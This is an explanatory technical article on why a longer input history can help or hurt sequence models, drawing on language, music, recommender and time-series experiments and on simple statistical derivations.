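# Does a longer input history improve sequence prediction, and why can it reduce accuracy?

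## Sequence models, their input window, and how window lengths are compared

A sequence model predicts the next item in an ordered series from the items that came before it. An online shop's recommender, for example, takes a customer's past purchases in order and gives each product in the catalogue a probability of being bought next. The shop has to decide how many past purchases to supply, such as the last 20 or the last 200. The longer list sometimes leads to worse recommendations, even though it contains everything in the shorter one. The same problem occurs with models that continue a text, forecast electricity demand or estimate whether a student will get the next exercise right.

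A model's input window is the sequence of past items it receives for one prediction, and L is the window's length. Forecasters of numerical series call it the look-back window. Most software has a maximum sequence length setting that limits the window by cutting off older items. The window can be shorter than this maximum. For a customer with 35 purchases, a maximum of 20 keeps only the latest 20, while a maximum of 200 leaves 165 positions empty.

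For words, products and other items from a fixed list, the usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the log probability that the model assigned to the item that came next. If the model assigned that item a probability of one quarter, the loss on it is 2 bits (using base-2 logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2² = 4, and is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. For numbers, the usual measure is squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better for all three measures.

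### How a window enters a model

A recurrent model reads the items one at a time and, after each one, updates its state, a fixed-size list of numbers: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the new item, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state and f is a function learned in training. The prediction depends only on the final state. In a history of 200 purchases, information about the first one can therefore affect the prediction only if it is still in the state after 199 further updates.

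The transformer is the standard attention model. An attention model keeps a separate vector for every item in the window and compares each one with the vector at the latest position to get item i's score, sᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), which are all positive and sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the items' vectors, and a transformer stacks several such layers. The model can access the first purchase as directly as the last, although every added item takes some share of the weight. In training, the computation needed for the scores grows with the square of the window length L.

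### Splitting the loss in two

A simple identity helps to sort out what a longer window does:

loss at window L = loss of the ideal predictor with window L + learning error at window L

The ideal predictor assigns each possible next item its true probability given the L items in the window. The learning error is how much a trained model's loss exceeds the ideal predictor's. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, split cross-entropy loss into these two parts. The learning error is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. For squared error, the ideal forecast is the mean of the next value given the window, and the learning error is the average squared difference between the model's forecast and that mean.

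The first term, the ideal loss, cannot rise with L. An ideal predictor given 200 purchases could ignore the oldest 180 and do exactly as well as one given only the latest 20, so it will use the older purchases only where they help. This holds on average over the same set of predictions, though an old purchase may still be misleading for a particular customer. Nobody can compute the ideal loss for real text, but Shi and colleagues approximated it with strong language models and found that it is roughly a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of L, so each further stretch of text lowers the loss by less than the one before.

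The second term, the learning error, has no such guarantee and can rise with a longer input. In a made-up example, going from 20 purchases to 200 lowers the ideal loss from 6.0 bits to 5.9 but raises the learning error from 0.5 to 0.8. The total rises from 6.5 to 6.7, so the shop gets worse predictions from more information. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives an extreme hypothetical example, in which a text contains a user's hashed password, the output of a one-way scrambling function, shortly before the password itself. An ideal predictor could try passwords until one matched the hash, so the hash lowers the ideal loss. No practical model can do this, so the learning error grows by the same amount and the measured loss doesn't change.

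The split also makes it possible to infer growth in the learning error from measured losses alone. In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) trained small transformers on folk tunes with windows from 6 to 336 tokens, each token a sixteenth-note step. The loss rose from 1.391 bits per token at a window of 6 to 1.529 at 48, then fell to 0.405 at 336, where the window was long enough to include earlier playings of a repeated passage. The ideal loss cannot have risen between 6 and 48 tokens, so the learning error must have grown by at least 0.138 bits per token, subject to noise in the test sample.

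### Retraining, truncation and grouping

Claims that a longer input history improves or reduces accuracy are based on three kinds of experiment, and people often treat a result from one kind as if it came from another.

Retraining, as in Fathi's sweep, means training a new model at each window length and testing it at that length. The shop can use this method to decide which window to build for under one particular training recipe. It does not measure how much of a long window any single model uses, and its results also vary by chance between training runs. At 96 tokens, Fathi's three runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.326 bits, because not all of them had learned to copy repeated passages.

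Truncation gives a trained model less history at test time to measure how much it depends on the older items. But a model trained on full windows may do badly on a short one because it has never had such an input. O'Connor and Andreas showed that this kind of mismatch between training and test inputs can matter considerably. When they trained a model on Wikipedia passages whose distant part kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, its long-range predictions got slightly better, whereas similar deletions made only at test time made predictions considerably worse.

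Fathi took a 336-token music model, kept the last 6 tokens of its input and replaced the rest with notes from another piece. The loss was 1.692 bits, against 1.391 for a model trained on 6-token inputs. With 192 genuine tokens, the corresponding losses were nearly equal, at 0.591 and 0.567. Truncating a long-window model's input was therefore a fair way to estimate the loss of a model trained on shorter inputs when the cut was mild, but a poor way when it was severe. Similarly, *WorldToken* (2026) found that robot control policies trained on short histories recovered much of the success that long-history policies lost under truncation.

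Results can also vary erratically with input length. *IntentTwin* (2026) tested one language model, fine-tuned on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, at five input limits. The model chose exactly the right action in 38% of cases at 256 tokens, 43% at 768, under 10% at 1,024 and 74.5% at 2,048. An input of 1,024 tokens probably does not hold so much less usable evidence than one of 768, and the paper warns against treating the sweep as evidence about training at other lengths. Giving a model a longer history than it had in training raises the same difficulty, because it tests length generalisation regardless of how useful the extra items are.

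Grouping compares cases that happen to have long histories with cases that have short ones. *LESSRec* (2026) sorts test users into those with fewer than 10 past interactions, 10 to 14, and 15 to 20, and finds that its recommender's lead over an earlier one, TIGER, grows from 23.4% in the shortest group to 46.7% in the longest. This compares the two recommenders fairly within each group, but it is weak evidence about window length because people with long records differ in other ways. They shop more, perhaps for different things, and may be easier or harder to predict at any window length.

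*Reasoning to Rank* (2026) ran both grouping and truncation on the same recommender. Across users grouped by length of history, its accuracy was about stable. When the experimenters took 100 cases with 20 past items and supplied only the most recent k, accuracy improved steadily as k grew. A reader with only the grouped results would have concluded that the amount of history hardly mattered. (One hundred cases is a small sample, and the short inputs may have been unfamiliar to the model.)

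### What else changes with the window

Even the right kind of experiment misleads if something else changes along with the window length. The best-known example concerns which predictions are scored. *Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) trained the same 16-layer transformer on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia with windows from 32 to 3,072 tokens. The quick way to score such a model is to cut the test text into chunks as long as the window and process each one separately. The tokens at the start of a chunk then have almost no history, and the average prediction uses only about half the window. Shorter chunks create more of these starts, so a larger share of tokens has little history. Only half of the tokens in a 128-token chunk have at least 64 tokens before them, compared with about 94% in a 1,024-token chunk. *Shortformer* calls this the early token curse.

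Sliding-window scoring moves the window forward one token at a time and counts only the newest prediction, so nearly every prediction is based on a full window. This is far slower, by a factor of almost 300 for the model with the longest window, but it changes how the window lengths compare.

| Window L (tokens) | Perplexity, separate chunks | Perplexity, sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 35.37 | 24.98 |
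| 128 | 23.81 | 19.76 |
| 512 | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 1,536 | 19.05 | 18.14 |
| 3,072 | 18.65 | 17.92 |

When scored in chunks, the models keep improving as the window grows to 3,072 tokens. With a sliding window, the gain from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens is only 0.05, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.24 that Press and colleagues report for the longest model under chunk scoring. Over the whole range of window lengths, the improvement in cross-entropy (in natural-log units) falls from 0.64 with chunk scoring to 0.33 with a sliding window, so chunk boundaries accounted for about half of the apparent benefit of long windows.

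Press and colleagues also trained a model on 128-token inputs for 50 epochs before switching to 3,072-token inputs, and its sliding-window perplexity fell to 16.89. Longer final windows did help with this staged training. The plateau beyond 1,024 tokens was therefore learning error caused by the training recipe, and it doesn't show that Wikipedia articles lack useful information beyond that length.

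Later experiments use various methods to keep the prediction targets the same across window lengths. *Efficient Sequential Recommendation for Long Term User Interest Via Personalization* (2026) always takes a user's last item as the target and shortens only the history before it. Fathi scores the same notes at every length, which requires dropping every tune too short for the longest window. This removes 173 of the 302 test tunes in one Irish collection, so the results describe only long tunes.

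*SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires test passages to fit inside the shortest window among the models compared. This is fair to all the models, but it changes the question. Every model receives the same short text, so the ideal loss is the same for all of them, and any difference between them is learning error that the training window caused. In that setting, Zhu and colleagues found that shorter training windows gave better results. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained on long books and found that an intermediate length worked best, about 2,048 tokens for question benchmarks and 8,192 for language modelling. Neither finding settles whether a longer history available at test time would improve a prediction.

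Changing the window length can also change the amount of training data. *MLLMRec-R1* (2026) reports that its film recommenders built on language models did best with 10 past items and worse with 20. It also notes that the 20-item setting excluded users with shorter histories, which left less training data. The smaller training set may account for some or all of the drop.

Comparisons can also be biased in favour of long windows. In *Sliding Window Training*, Joshi, Feng and colleagues (2024) at Netflix trained a recommender whose input is limited to 100 items. They used each user's latest 100 items and, in some passes, 100-item stretches from as far back as 1,000 interactions. Compared with training on only the latest 100, this raised mean reciprocal rank, a score that rewards placing the right item near the top of the list, by 8.8% with no change in input length. If they had raised the limit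 to 1,000 instead, the model would also have trained on those older interactions, and the gain might have been attributed to the longer window. In *Is Sliding Window All You Need?*, Chakrabarty and Pal (2026) repeated the experiment on public shopping data and gained about 6%, while training time rose by about 400%. Those users averaged only 18 interactions, far fewer than the window holds, so extra training may explain more of this gain than older history does.

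Window lengths can be compared using equal training tokens or equal machine time. Both are defensible, but they could favour different lengths. Press and colleagues fixed each training batch at 9,216 tokens, which makes 288 sequences of 32 tokens or 3 of 3,072. Uzunoglu and colleagues gave every model the same 10 billion tokens and the same number of updates, but the longer windows used more computation. Press and colleagues' model processed about 28,000 training tokens a second with a 256-token window and about 14,000 with a 3,072-token window, so equal machine time would have given the short-window model about twice the training data.

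Padding is a smaller problem. Many programs fill short sequences with zeros up to the maximum length, and a model that does not mask the zeros processes them as data. Hiray and Duppada (2017), in *Agree to Disagree*, used a recurrent network to classify whether a forum reply agrees with the post it answers. Their F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 0.806 with a maximum of 32 words, 0.804 with 64 and 0.796 with 128. The average post had 46 words and the average reply 65. They attribute the drop to the zeros, but they did not test that explanation, and the differences are small.

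Finally, using the same learning rate, regularisation and similar settings at every length makes for a clean experiment, but those settings may suit one length better than another. Zhu and colleagues did this with the batch size and learning-rate schedule, and Chakrabarty and Pal concede that a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed their gap. *Shortformer* took its settings from a published model with a window of 3,072 tokens, so any advantage should have gone to the longest window, but that window still did no better than one of 1,024 tokens under sliding-window scoring.

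## What older inputs can add: remote dependence, repetition and identifying the process

An older item helps an ideal predictor only if it changes the probabilities for the next item. Let Y be the next item, W the present window and Z one item further back. The ideal loss with window W is the conditional entropy H(Y|W), the average of −log p(Y|W), and adding Z lowers it by

H(Y|W) − H(Y|W,Z) = average of log [ p(Y|W,Z) / p(Y|W) ]

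The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities with Z and those without it, averaged over all histories. It is never negative, so the ideal loss cannot rise when the window grows. This quantity is called the conditional mutual information between Y and Z given W. It is zero if Z never changes the probabilities, and it may be almost zero for a very old item.

Squared error works the same way. If m(W) is the mean of Y given the window and m(W,Z) is the mean given the older item as well, then

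average (Y − m(W))² = average (Y − m(W,Z))² + average (m(W,Z) − m(W))²

The cross term is zero because the error of the better forecast is uncorrelated with anything computed from W and Z. The gain from Z is therefore the average squared change it makes to the forecast.

The words "given W" matter because an older value can be correlated with the next one and still add nothing to a forecast that uses recent values. Take a daily series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. Values ten days apart have a correlation of 0.35, but a forecaster who has yesterday's value learns nothing more from the value ten days back. An older input can also be useful when it has little predictive value alone. In a melody, one note from a hundred notes ago is very little use on its own, but it becomes useful if the notes before it match the notes just played, because the tune may be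 repeating. A plot of correlation against distance is therefore a poor guide to how long a window should be.

The total gain is also limited. Entropy over a fixed list of items cannot fall below zero, so if the ideal loss with 20 purchases is 6.0 bits, all the older purchases together can save at most 6.0 bits, however many there are. The gain per added purchase must therefore approach zero in the long run, but it can shrink quickly or slowly, and smoothly or in jumps.

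### How quickly the gain fades

The benefit of older inputs varies across four simple numerical series. The table gives the ideal squared error of a one-step-ahead forecast for each series, as a percentage above the error with an unlimited window.

| Series | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite memory: 0.8 × the previous value, plus noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential decay: a new shock plus half the previous shock | 5.0% | 0.02% | under 0.0001% | practically 0 |
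| Power-law decay: fractional noise with d = 0.3 | 7.5% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| Weekly cycle: 0.8 × the value 7 days earlier, plus noise | 178% | 178% | 0 | 0 |

In the second series the forecaster sees the values but not the shocks, and has to work back to the latest shock from the values. Each extra value cuts the remaining excess to about a quarter, so ten values are as good as a thousand. The weekly series behaves quite differently. Nothing improves until the window reaches the seventh day, and then the whole gain arrives at once. An experimenter who tried windows of one to five days would find a flat curve and might conclude that history was useless. (Electricity demand has peaks of this kind at a day and a week.)

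Fractional noise is a standard model of long memory. Each value is a weighted sum of all earlier values plus new noise. The weight on the value j steps back shrinks roughly as j^−(1+d), where d, the strength of the memory, lies between 0 and 0.5. With d = 0.3, the latest value has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.105 and the tenth most recent about 0.012.

Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, which also bounds the state that recurrent models need for slowly fading memory, gives a simple law for the window. If V(L) is the ideal squared error with the last L values and V(∞) the error with all of them, then for large L

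[V(L) − V(∞)] / V(∞) ≈ d² / L

The law follows from the partial autocorrelations. The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between two values k steps apart after removing the influence of the values between them, and for fractional noise it equals d/(k − d). Adding the k-th value to the window multiplies the squared error by 1 − d²/(k − d)². The squared error with a window of length L therefore exceeds the error with the full history by a fraction of about the sum of d²/k² over all k beyond L, which is close to d²/L.

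With d = 0.3 this gives 0.9% at L = 10 and 0.09% at L = 100. Going from 10 values to 100 can therefore improve the forecast by only about 0.8%, even though the process has long memory in the technical sense. Even with d close to its maximum of 0.5, the excess at L = 10 would be about 2.5%. The sum of the squares of the omitted weights is a poor estimate of the excess because it falls too fast as L grows, as L^−1.6 for d = 0.3. Distant values in such a series drift up and down together, so the small errors from omitting them add up instead of cancelling.

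### Exact repetition in music

Repetition can produce much larger gains than fading memory, and these gains appear at longer histories. In Fathi's music experiments, the gain depended heavily on the collection. The table gives the loss in bits per token. A "repeat in view" means the 16 tokens before the target, one bar in common time, also occur earlier in the 336-token window.

| Collection | Loss at 6 tokens | Loss at 336 tokens | Reduction | Targets with a repeat in view |
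|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham folk tunes | 1.391 | 0.405 | 71% | 71.0% |
| O'Neill's Irish tunes | 1.692 | 0.497 | 71% | 73.3% |
| MusicNet classical scores | 2.512 | 2.067 | 18% | 10.5% |
| MAESTRO piano performances | 3.283 | 2.987 | 9% | 0.8% |

Four collections are too few for a statistical test, but the Nottingham tunes allow a closer look. When a 16-token passage recurs there, the next token is the same as last time in 97% of cases. The models' loss fell only when the window included the earlier occurrence. With 192 tokens of history, the loss was 0.20 bits on notes following a passage that had last occurred 81 to 176 tokens back. When the passage had last occurred 177 to 320 tokens back, out of reach, the loss was 0.96 bits, about the same as on notes with no repeat. Lengthening the window to 336 tokens cut the loss on those notes with more distant repeats to 0.18 bits.

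To check that the models were using the earlier playing of a repeated passage, Fathi overwrote it with notes from another tune and left the latest 16 tokens unchanged. The 336-token model's loss on repeated passages rose from 0.19 to 1.06 bits. When Fathi overwrote the same amount of history elsewhere in the window, the loss stayed at 0.19. In a second test, Fathi changed only the note that had followed the earlier playing, and the model's probability for the new note rose from 0.3% to 62%. These results are strong evidence of copying, much stronger than the match between repeats and gains in the table.

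A very simple program can recover most of the long-window gain on three of the four music datasets. Fathi's copy baseline searches for an earlier match to the last 32 tokens, or failing that the last 16 or 8, and combines the note that followed the match with the 6-token model's predictions. It reached 0.469 bits on the Nottingham tunes, recovering 94% of the gain. It recovered 97% on O'Neill's tunes, 72% on MusicNet and only 11% on MAESTRO. The long-window gain on MAESTRO was small, and most of it came by 96 tokens, on notes without any exact repeat. Its source remains unknown.

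The MusicNet result also shows that a transformer can fail to use helpful history in its window. On the 18% of MusicNet notes with a match of at least 8 tokens, the copy baseline had a loss of 0.88 bits, while the 336-token transformer had a loss of 1.60. Training also mattered on the Nottingham tunes. Fathi trained ten models with 96-token windows for 200 epochs each. Six abruptly learned to copy, between epochs 41 and 172, and four never did. All ten models with 192-token windows learned to copy by epoch 60. Only 16.5% of notes have a repeat in view at 96 tokens, against 53% at 192, so the shorter window gives a model fewer repeats to learn from.

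Some model designs cannot use a repeat. Fathi also trained predictors on a shortened version of the tunes, in which a code of 64 binary digits replaces every six tokens. A transformer's loss on these codes fell from 0.857 bits per digit with 6 tokens of history to 0.465 with 336. A second predictor, which averaged all positions in the window before predicting, did about as well with up to 48 tokens. With longer histories, its loss rose to 0.891 and stayed there. Averaging the 56 codes in the longest window probably makes it hard to pick out the one that followed the earlier playing of a repeated passage.

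An earlier draft of the study had used this averaging predictor, and it reported the opposite result. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points between 5 and 16 tokens of history and then stayed flat up to 341, so history seemed to "saturate" at 16 tokens. When Fathi audited the draft, three more faults turned up:

- The Nottingham data contained three versions of each tune, and a random split put them on both sides. For 92.4% of the test sequences, the training data held another version of the same tune. A model that has memorised a tune can continue it from a few notes, which hides the value of a longer window.
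- Each code drew on about 22 tokens and overlapped with its neighbours, so the codes just before the target already contained part of the answer. This produced a false gain at short windows that ended once the overlap ran out.
- The software estimated a separate tempo for each file. The median Nottingham tune came out 1.64 times too long, and the same melody could land on different time grids in different files.

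The first corrected version still had a fault. Its two attention layers each covered half of the window, so a nominal 336-token model could copy well from only about 168 tokens back. Fathi did not remove the faults one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The 71% figure also needs careful interpretation. In the folk collections, written repeat signs become exact note-for-note copies, and the representation keeps only the highest note at each step. A pianist's recording, sampled every 125 milliseconds, rarely reproduces a passage exactly. The contrast between folk and classical music is therefore partly a contrast between printed scores and live performance. The O'Neill's tunes that were too short for the experiment were also less repetitive, with 24% of their notes following a repeated passage, compared with 63% in the tunes that Fathi kept.

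### Identifying which process produced the sequence

A longer window can also help identify the process, even when no particular old item matters. The figures for fractional noise above assume that the process is known, including d. A model used for thousands of shops, rivers or electricity meters has to infer from the window which kind of series it is forecasting.

Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, divide the forecasting problem into two tasks. Process identification means inferring which process produced the window, and conditional forecasting means predicting the next value once the process is known. If φ stands for the parameters of the process, the ideal forecast under squared error is

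E[Y | W] = Σ E[Y | W, φ] × p(φ | W), summed over all possible φ

(with an integral in place of the sum when φ varies continuously). The first factor is the right forecast for process φ, and the second is the probability of that process given the window. The ideal forecast is therefore a posterior average, which is an average over all the possible processes, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose that half of all series follow the rule "0.8 times the previous value plus noise" and the other half follow "−0.8 times the previous value plus noise", with a noise variance of 0.36. Both kinds then have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the latest value is 1, the best forecast is 0.8 for the first kind and −0.8 for the second. The latest value alone can't distinguish the two kinds, so the best forecast from a window of one is 0. Its average squared error is 1, compared with 0.36 for a forecaster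 who knows the rule. If the value before the latest is also 1, the probability of the first rule rises to about 99%, because two 1s in a row are far more likely under that rule, and the forecast moves to 0.78. The older value helps only by identifying the rule, since it has no direct influence on the next value in either kind of series.

Butera and colleagues prove the general version. Let every process in the family have memory P, meaning that the next value depends only on the last P values and fresh noise. For a window of length W ≥ P, the ideal squared error is

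noise variance + average of Var( E[Y | last P values, φ] | window )

The second term measures how much the forecasts differ among the processes consistent with the window. At W = P, it is positive unless the last P values determine the right forecast. Reaching the minimum error therefore requires a window longer than P. The proof uses only the law of total variance and the mild assumption that some windows of length P fit two processes with different forecasts. The theorem does not give a sufficient length, which depends on how varied the processes are and how quickly the data distinguish them.

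They illustrated this by training small recurrent networks on 1,000 simulated series with P = 2, each with its own randomly drawn coefficients. A network trained on a single series came close to the minimum error with a window of 2. One network shared by all the series came close only with much longer windows. They then gave the shared network a block of 46 older values from the same series, separated from the recent window by a gap, and it came close to the minimum with a recent window of 2. By construction, those older values had no direct effect on the next one, so they must have helped the network identify the process that generated the series.

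Butera and colleagues ran a similar test on Moirai2 and TimerXL, two large forecasting models trained on many kinds of series. They used hourly records of traffic in San Diego, electricity use by Irish businesses, and temperature and sunlight across the United States. The models received the latest 24 hours plus a stretch of older data that ended two weeks before those 24 hours began. On most of the datasets, lengthening the older stretch reduced the error much as lengthening an unbroken window did. They conclude that the models use part of their input to identify the process. That seems right, but a two-week gap keeps the hours and weekdays aligned, so the older data could also supply the usual daily pattern at the correct hours. The simulated series have no such cycle, so they give cleaner evidence.

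The best window therefore depends on what else the model has learned to forecast. In another simulation, networks trained on several families of series did worse at a fixed window than networks trained only on the family being forecast, but caught up when given longer windows. On the real data, Moirai2 and TimerXL also needed much longer windows to reach the same error as a smaller model trained only on the target dataset. This may explain why the best windows for popular forecasting benchmarks are often much longer than the partial autocorrelations of the data would suggest. It also suggests that a model could save computation by summarizing the old data once and reusing the summary for many forecasts. Butera and colleagues found that models built this way often did about as well with short recent windows as ordinary models did with long ones. The summary goes out of date if the process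 changes.

### Older text

Written language seems to offer all of these benefits: direct references to earlier passages, repeated names and phrases, and clues to the subject and style. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English texts and concluded that uncertainty levelled off after about 100 characters of history. Researchers have since been able to use language models to measure the effect of much longer histories.

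In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured the loss of four models on web pages, Wikipedia articles and poems. The loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters on the web pages, but it levelled off on the poems. Their method doesn't separate the effect of history from that of position, because they started each input near the beginning of a web page. Predictions with more history therefore also came later in the page, where the text may be easier or harder to predict.

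Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) avoid this problem in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*. They scored the same 32-token passages, taken from 500 old books and 500 scientific documents, with different amounts of preceding text. For all four models, the loss fell with each of twelve doublings of the history. The reduction from each doubling shrank as a power of the history's length, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38. With an exponent of 0.3, each reduction is about 81% as large as the one before. Each doubling also adds twice as much text as the previous one, so the reduction per added character drops by about 60% each time.

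The gains are called "self-similar" because they follow the same pattern at every scale, up to a constant factor. As a check, Lufkin and colleagues measured how many bits knowing one passage saves in predicting the next passage of equal length. This total should grow as a power of passage length, with an exponent equal to 1 minus the exponent for doublings, and the two estimates agreed to within about 0.07. Computer code and formal mathematical proofs did not follow the pattern. For code, the saving per doubling stayed flat up to about a thousand characters, then declined.

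Part of the measured decline could still be learning error, if the models handle short inputs badly, but the close agreement between models of different sizes and makers is evidence against learning error explaining all of it. Scheibner and colleagues also found, without using a language model, that characters thousands of positions apart in web text are slightly dependent on each other. However, as the series with the 0.9 coefficient showed, such dependence can exist even when the older item adds no information beyond what the items in between provide.

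*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75–80% of the predictions sampled from long documents, but its test misses some of the benefit of older text. Vakilian and colleagues kept only cases in which the model, given the full text, ranked the correct token first and well ahead of its nearest rival. They then looked for the shortest stretch of recent text that gave the same result. This leaves out the hard predictions and ignores any gain after the correct token has taken a clear lead. If more history raises that token's probability from 60% to 95%, the loss on it falls by 0.66 bits, yet the shorter history still counts as sufficient. When they instead required the whole set of probabilities to be close to those with the full text, short histories still dominated, but less so.

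The two findings are compatible because one is about the typical token and the other is about the average. If older text adds nothing for 80% of tokens and saves half a bit on each of the rest, the average loss falls by 0.1 bits. Scheibner and colleagues saw something like this. As the history grew, the models predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty, while the uncertainty of their other predictions fell slowly. The two changes contributed about equally to the fall in average uncertainty.

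It is less clear which kind of benefit accounts for the long, slow decline. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, attributes it to process identification. In this theory, each document has its own hidden grammar, a set of rules that are switched on or off, and a reader learns about a rule when the text first uses it. New rules keep appearing, but less and less often, so older text keeps helping by smaller and smaller amounts. This fits one finding of Lufkin and colleagues, that the total saving from one passage to the next grows as a power law in passage length. If a document had only a fixed number of things to identify, the saving would grow more slowly, with the logarithm of passage length.

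De Giuli fitted the theory to Scheibner and colleagues' curves, mostly with very good agreement over a wide range of lengths. This is only moderate support, since the fits have several adjustable parameters and De Giuli corrected some of them by hand. The fits also imply that the loss on web text will level off at 0.7 to 0.85 bits per character. But the measured curves for two of the models were still falling where the fitted ones had begun to flatten, and Lufkin and colleagues found no levelling off in much longer documents. When Lufkin and colleagues shuffled the older text in blocks of 24 to 2,400 tokens, leaving the latest block in place, the older text became less useful for prediction. Its order therefore matters as well as its words, and a theory in which history reveals only a document's topic and vocabulary would miss part of the gain.

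## Limited training data: why weakly informative inputs can cost more than they add

An ideal predictor would achieve the gains described in the previous section, but a trained model has to estimate the effect of each older input from a limited number of examples, and every estimate contains some error. When an input has only a small effect on the next item, the error in estimating that effect can reduce accuracy more than the input improves it.

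### A linear example

Take a series in which the next value Y depends on past inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, where xⱼ is the input from j steps back (lag j):

Y = 0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.125x₃ + … + noise

The weight on lag j is wⱼ = 0.5^j. The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance σ² = 1. A forecaster who does not know the weights estimates the first k by least squares from n training cases.

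Each estimated weight has a random error with a variance of about σ²/n. An error of e in the weight on lag j shifts the forecast by e·xⱼ, and because xⱼ has a variance of 1, this adds about σ²/n to the average squared error. Estimating k weights therefore costs about kσ²/n, while leaving out a lag costs its squared weight. Together:

excess error ≈ kσ²/n + sum of wⱼ² over all lags beyond k

No forecaster can avoid the noise variance, and the excess error is the amount above it. Estimation adds learning error, while using a shorter window raises the ideal loss by omitting lags.

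| Lags used (k) | Cost of omitted lags | Excess error, n = 200 | Excess error, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.005 | **0.020** | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.025 | **0.0028** |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.0031 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |

With 200 training cases, the best window is three lags, and using ten makes the excess error two and a half times as large. With 2,000 cases, the best window is five lags.

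Adding a lag increases the expected squared error by σ²/n, because its weight must be estimated, and reduces it by the square of that weight. A lag therefore improves accuracy only if its weight is larger than the standard error of the estimate. With 200 cases the standard error is 0.071, so lag 3, with a weight of 0.125, is worth including. Lag 4 has a real effect that an ideal predictor would use, but its weight is only 0.0625, so this forecaster does slightly better without it.

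The best window grows faster with the data when the weights shrink more slowly. Here each squared weight is a quarter of the one before, so each further lag requires four times as much data. If the weights shrank as 1/j instead, the best window for n cases would be about √n lags, which is 14 for 200 cases and 44 for 2,000.

The approximation kσ²/n underestimates the excess error when k is a sizeable fraction of n. For normally distributed inputs, the excess error is closer to kσ²/(n − k − 1). A forecaster who used 50 lags with 200 cases would have an excess error of about 0.34 and would do slightly worse than one who ignored the history and always forecast the average.

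Training error can't be used to detect this, because least squares can always lower it by using an extra lag to fit some of the noise. With k lags and n training cases, the average training error is about k/n below the true noise level and the average error on new cases is about k/n above it, so the gap is about 2k/n. With 200 cases, the gap grows from 0.01 at one lag to 0.03 at three and 0.10 at ten. Forecasts of new cases improve between one lag and three even though the gap triples, so a widening gap does not by itself show that the window is too long.

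In real series, neighbouring inputs are usually correlated, so an older lag adds less because recent lags already contain part of its information. The prediction error that comes from estimating coefficients by least squares stays the same. The error from leaving out lags is also harder to calculate. *Long-Context Linear System Identification (2024)* analyses fitting a linear model with a shorter window than the true one when the full window is too long to estimate efficiently. Its guarantee requires the combined influence of the omitted lags to stay below a fixed limit however long the series runs. The paper calls this a strong assumption, though some stable systems satisfy it.

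### What regularisation changes

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, which pulls the estimates towards zero. The simplest version, ridge regression, multiplies every estimate in this example by the same factor. With ten lags and 200 cases, the best factor lowers the excess error from 0.050 to 0.043. That is still more than twice the excess error of 0.020 from three lags with no penalty, because a factor small enough to suppress the noisy estimates for old lags also shrinks the accurate estimates for recent lags too much. Three lags remain the best choice even when each window length uses its own best factor.

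A separate factor for each lag works much better. The best factor for lag j is wⱼ² / (wⱼ² + σ²/n), and the lag then contributes

wⱼ² × (σ²/n) / (wⱼ² + σ²/n)

to the excess error. This is less than the cost of omitting the lag and also less than the cost of estimating it without a penalty. The total comes to about 0.017 with 200 cases, however long the window, so extra lags can no longer do harm.

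These factors depend on the true weights, which the forecaster is trying to find. A forecaster who expects older inputs to matter less can penalise them more heavily, which will work well if the expectation is right. But if the data follow a weekly cycle, this penalty would suppress the lag that matters most. Held-out data can help the forecaster choose between penalties, but noise affects that choice too.

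### Intrinsic dimension and the best look-back window

The number of lags is a poor measure of how much a neural network has to learn, because the network does not fit one weight per lag. In *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead use the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to reconstruct a window closely. For example, 20 or 30 numbers might describe 200 hourly temperatures well, because temperature changes smoothly.

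A longer window has a higher intrinsic dimension, d. Shi and colleagues assume that the variance along the i-th most variable coordinate shrinks as i^(−α), and that a window of dimension d reveals the d most variable coordinates. The total variance of the hidden coordinates is then proportional to 1/d^(α−1), and this determines how far the ideal loss is above its minimum.

For the learning error, they treat a network as dividing the space of possible windows into R regions and fitting a separate linear forecast in each. Larger networks have more regions. With n training cases and plenty of data, the total is

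loss ≈ constant + a / ((α−1)·d^(α−1)) + c·d²·R^(−4/d) + b·R·d / n

where a, b and c depend on the series, the noise and how far ahead the forecast reaches. The term with a is the cost of the history that the window omits. The term with c is the error from treating a curved relationship as straight within each region, and it grows with d because a fixed number of regions covers a higher-dimensional space more coarsely. The term with b is the estimation cost from the linear example, now with d coefficients in each of R regions.
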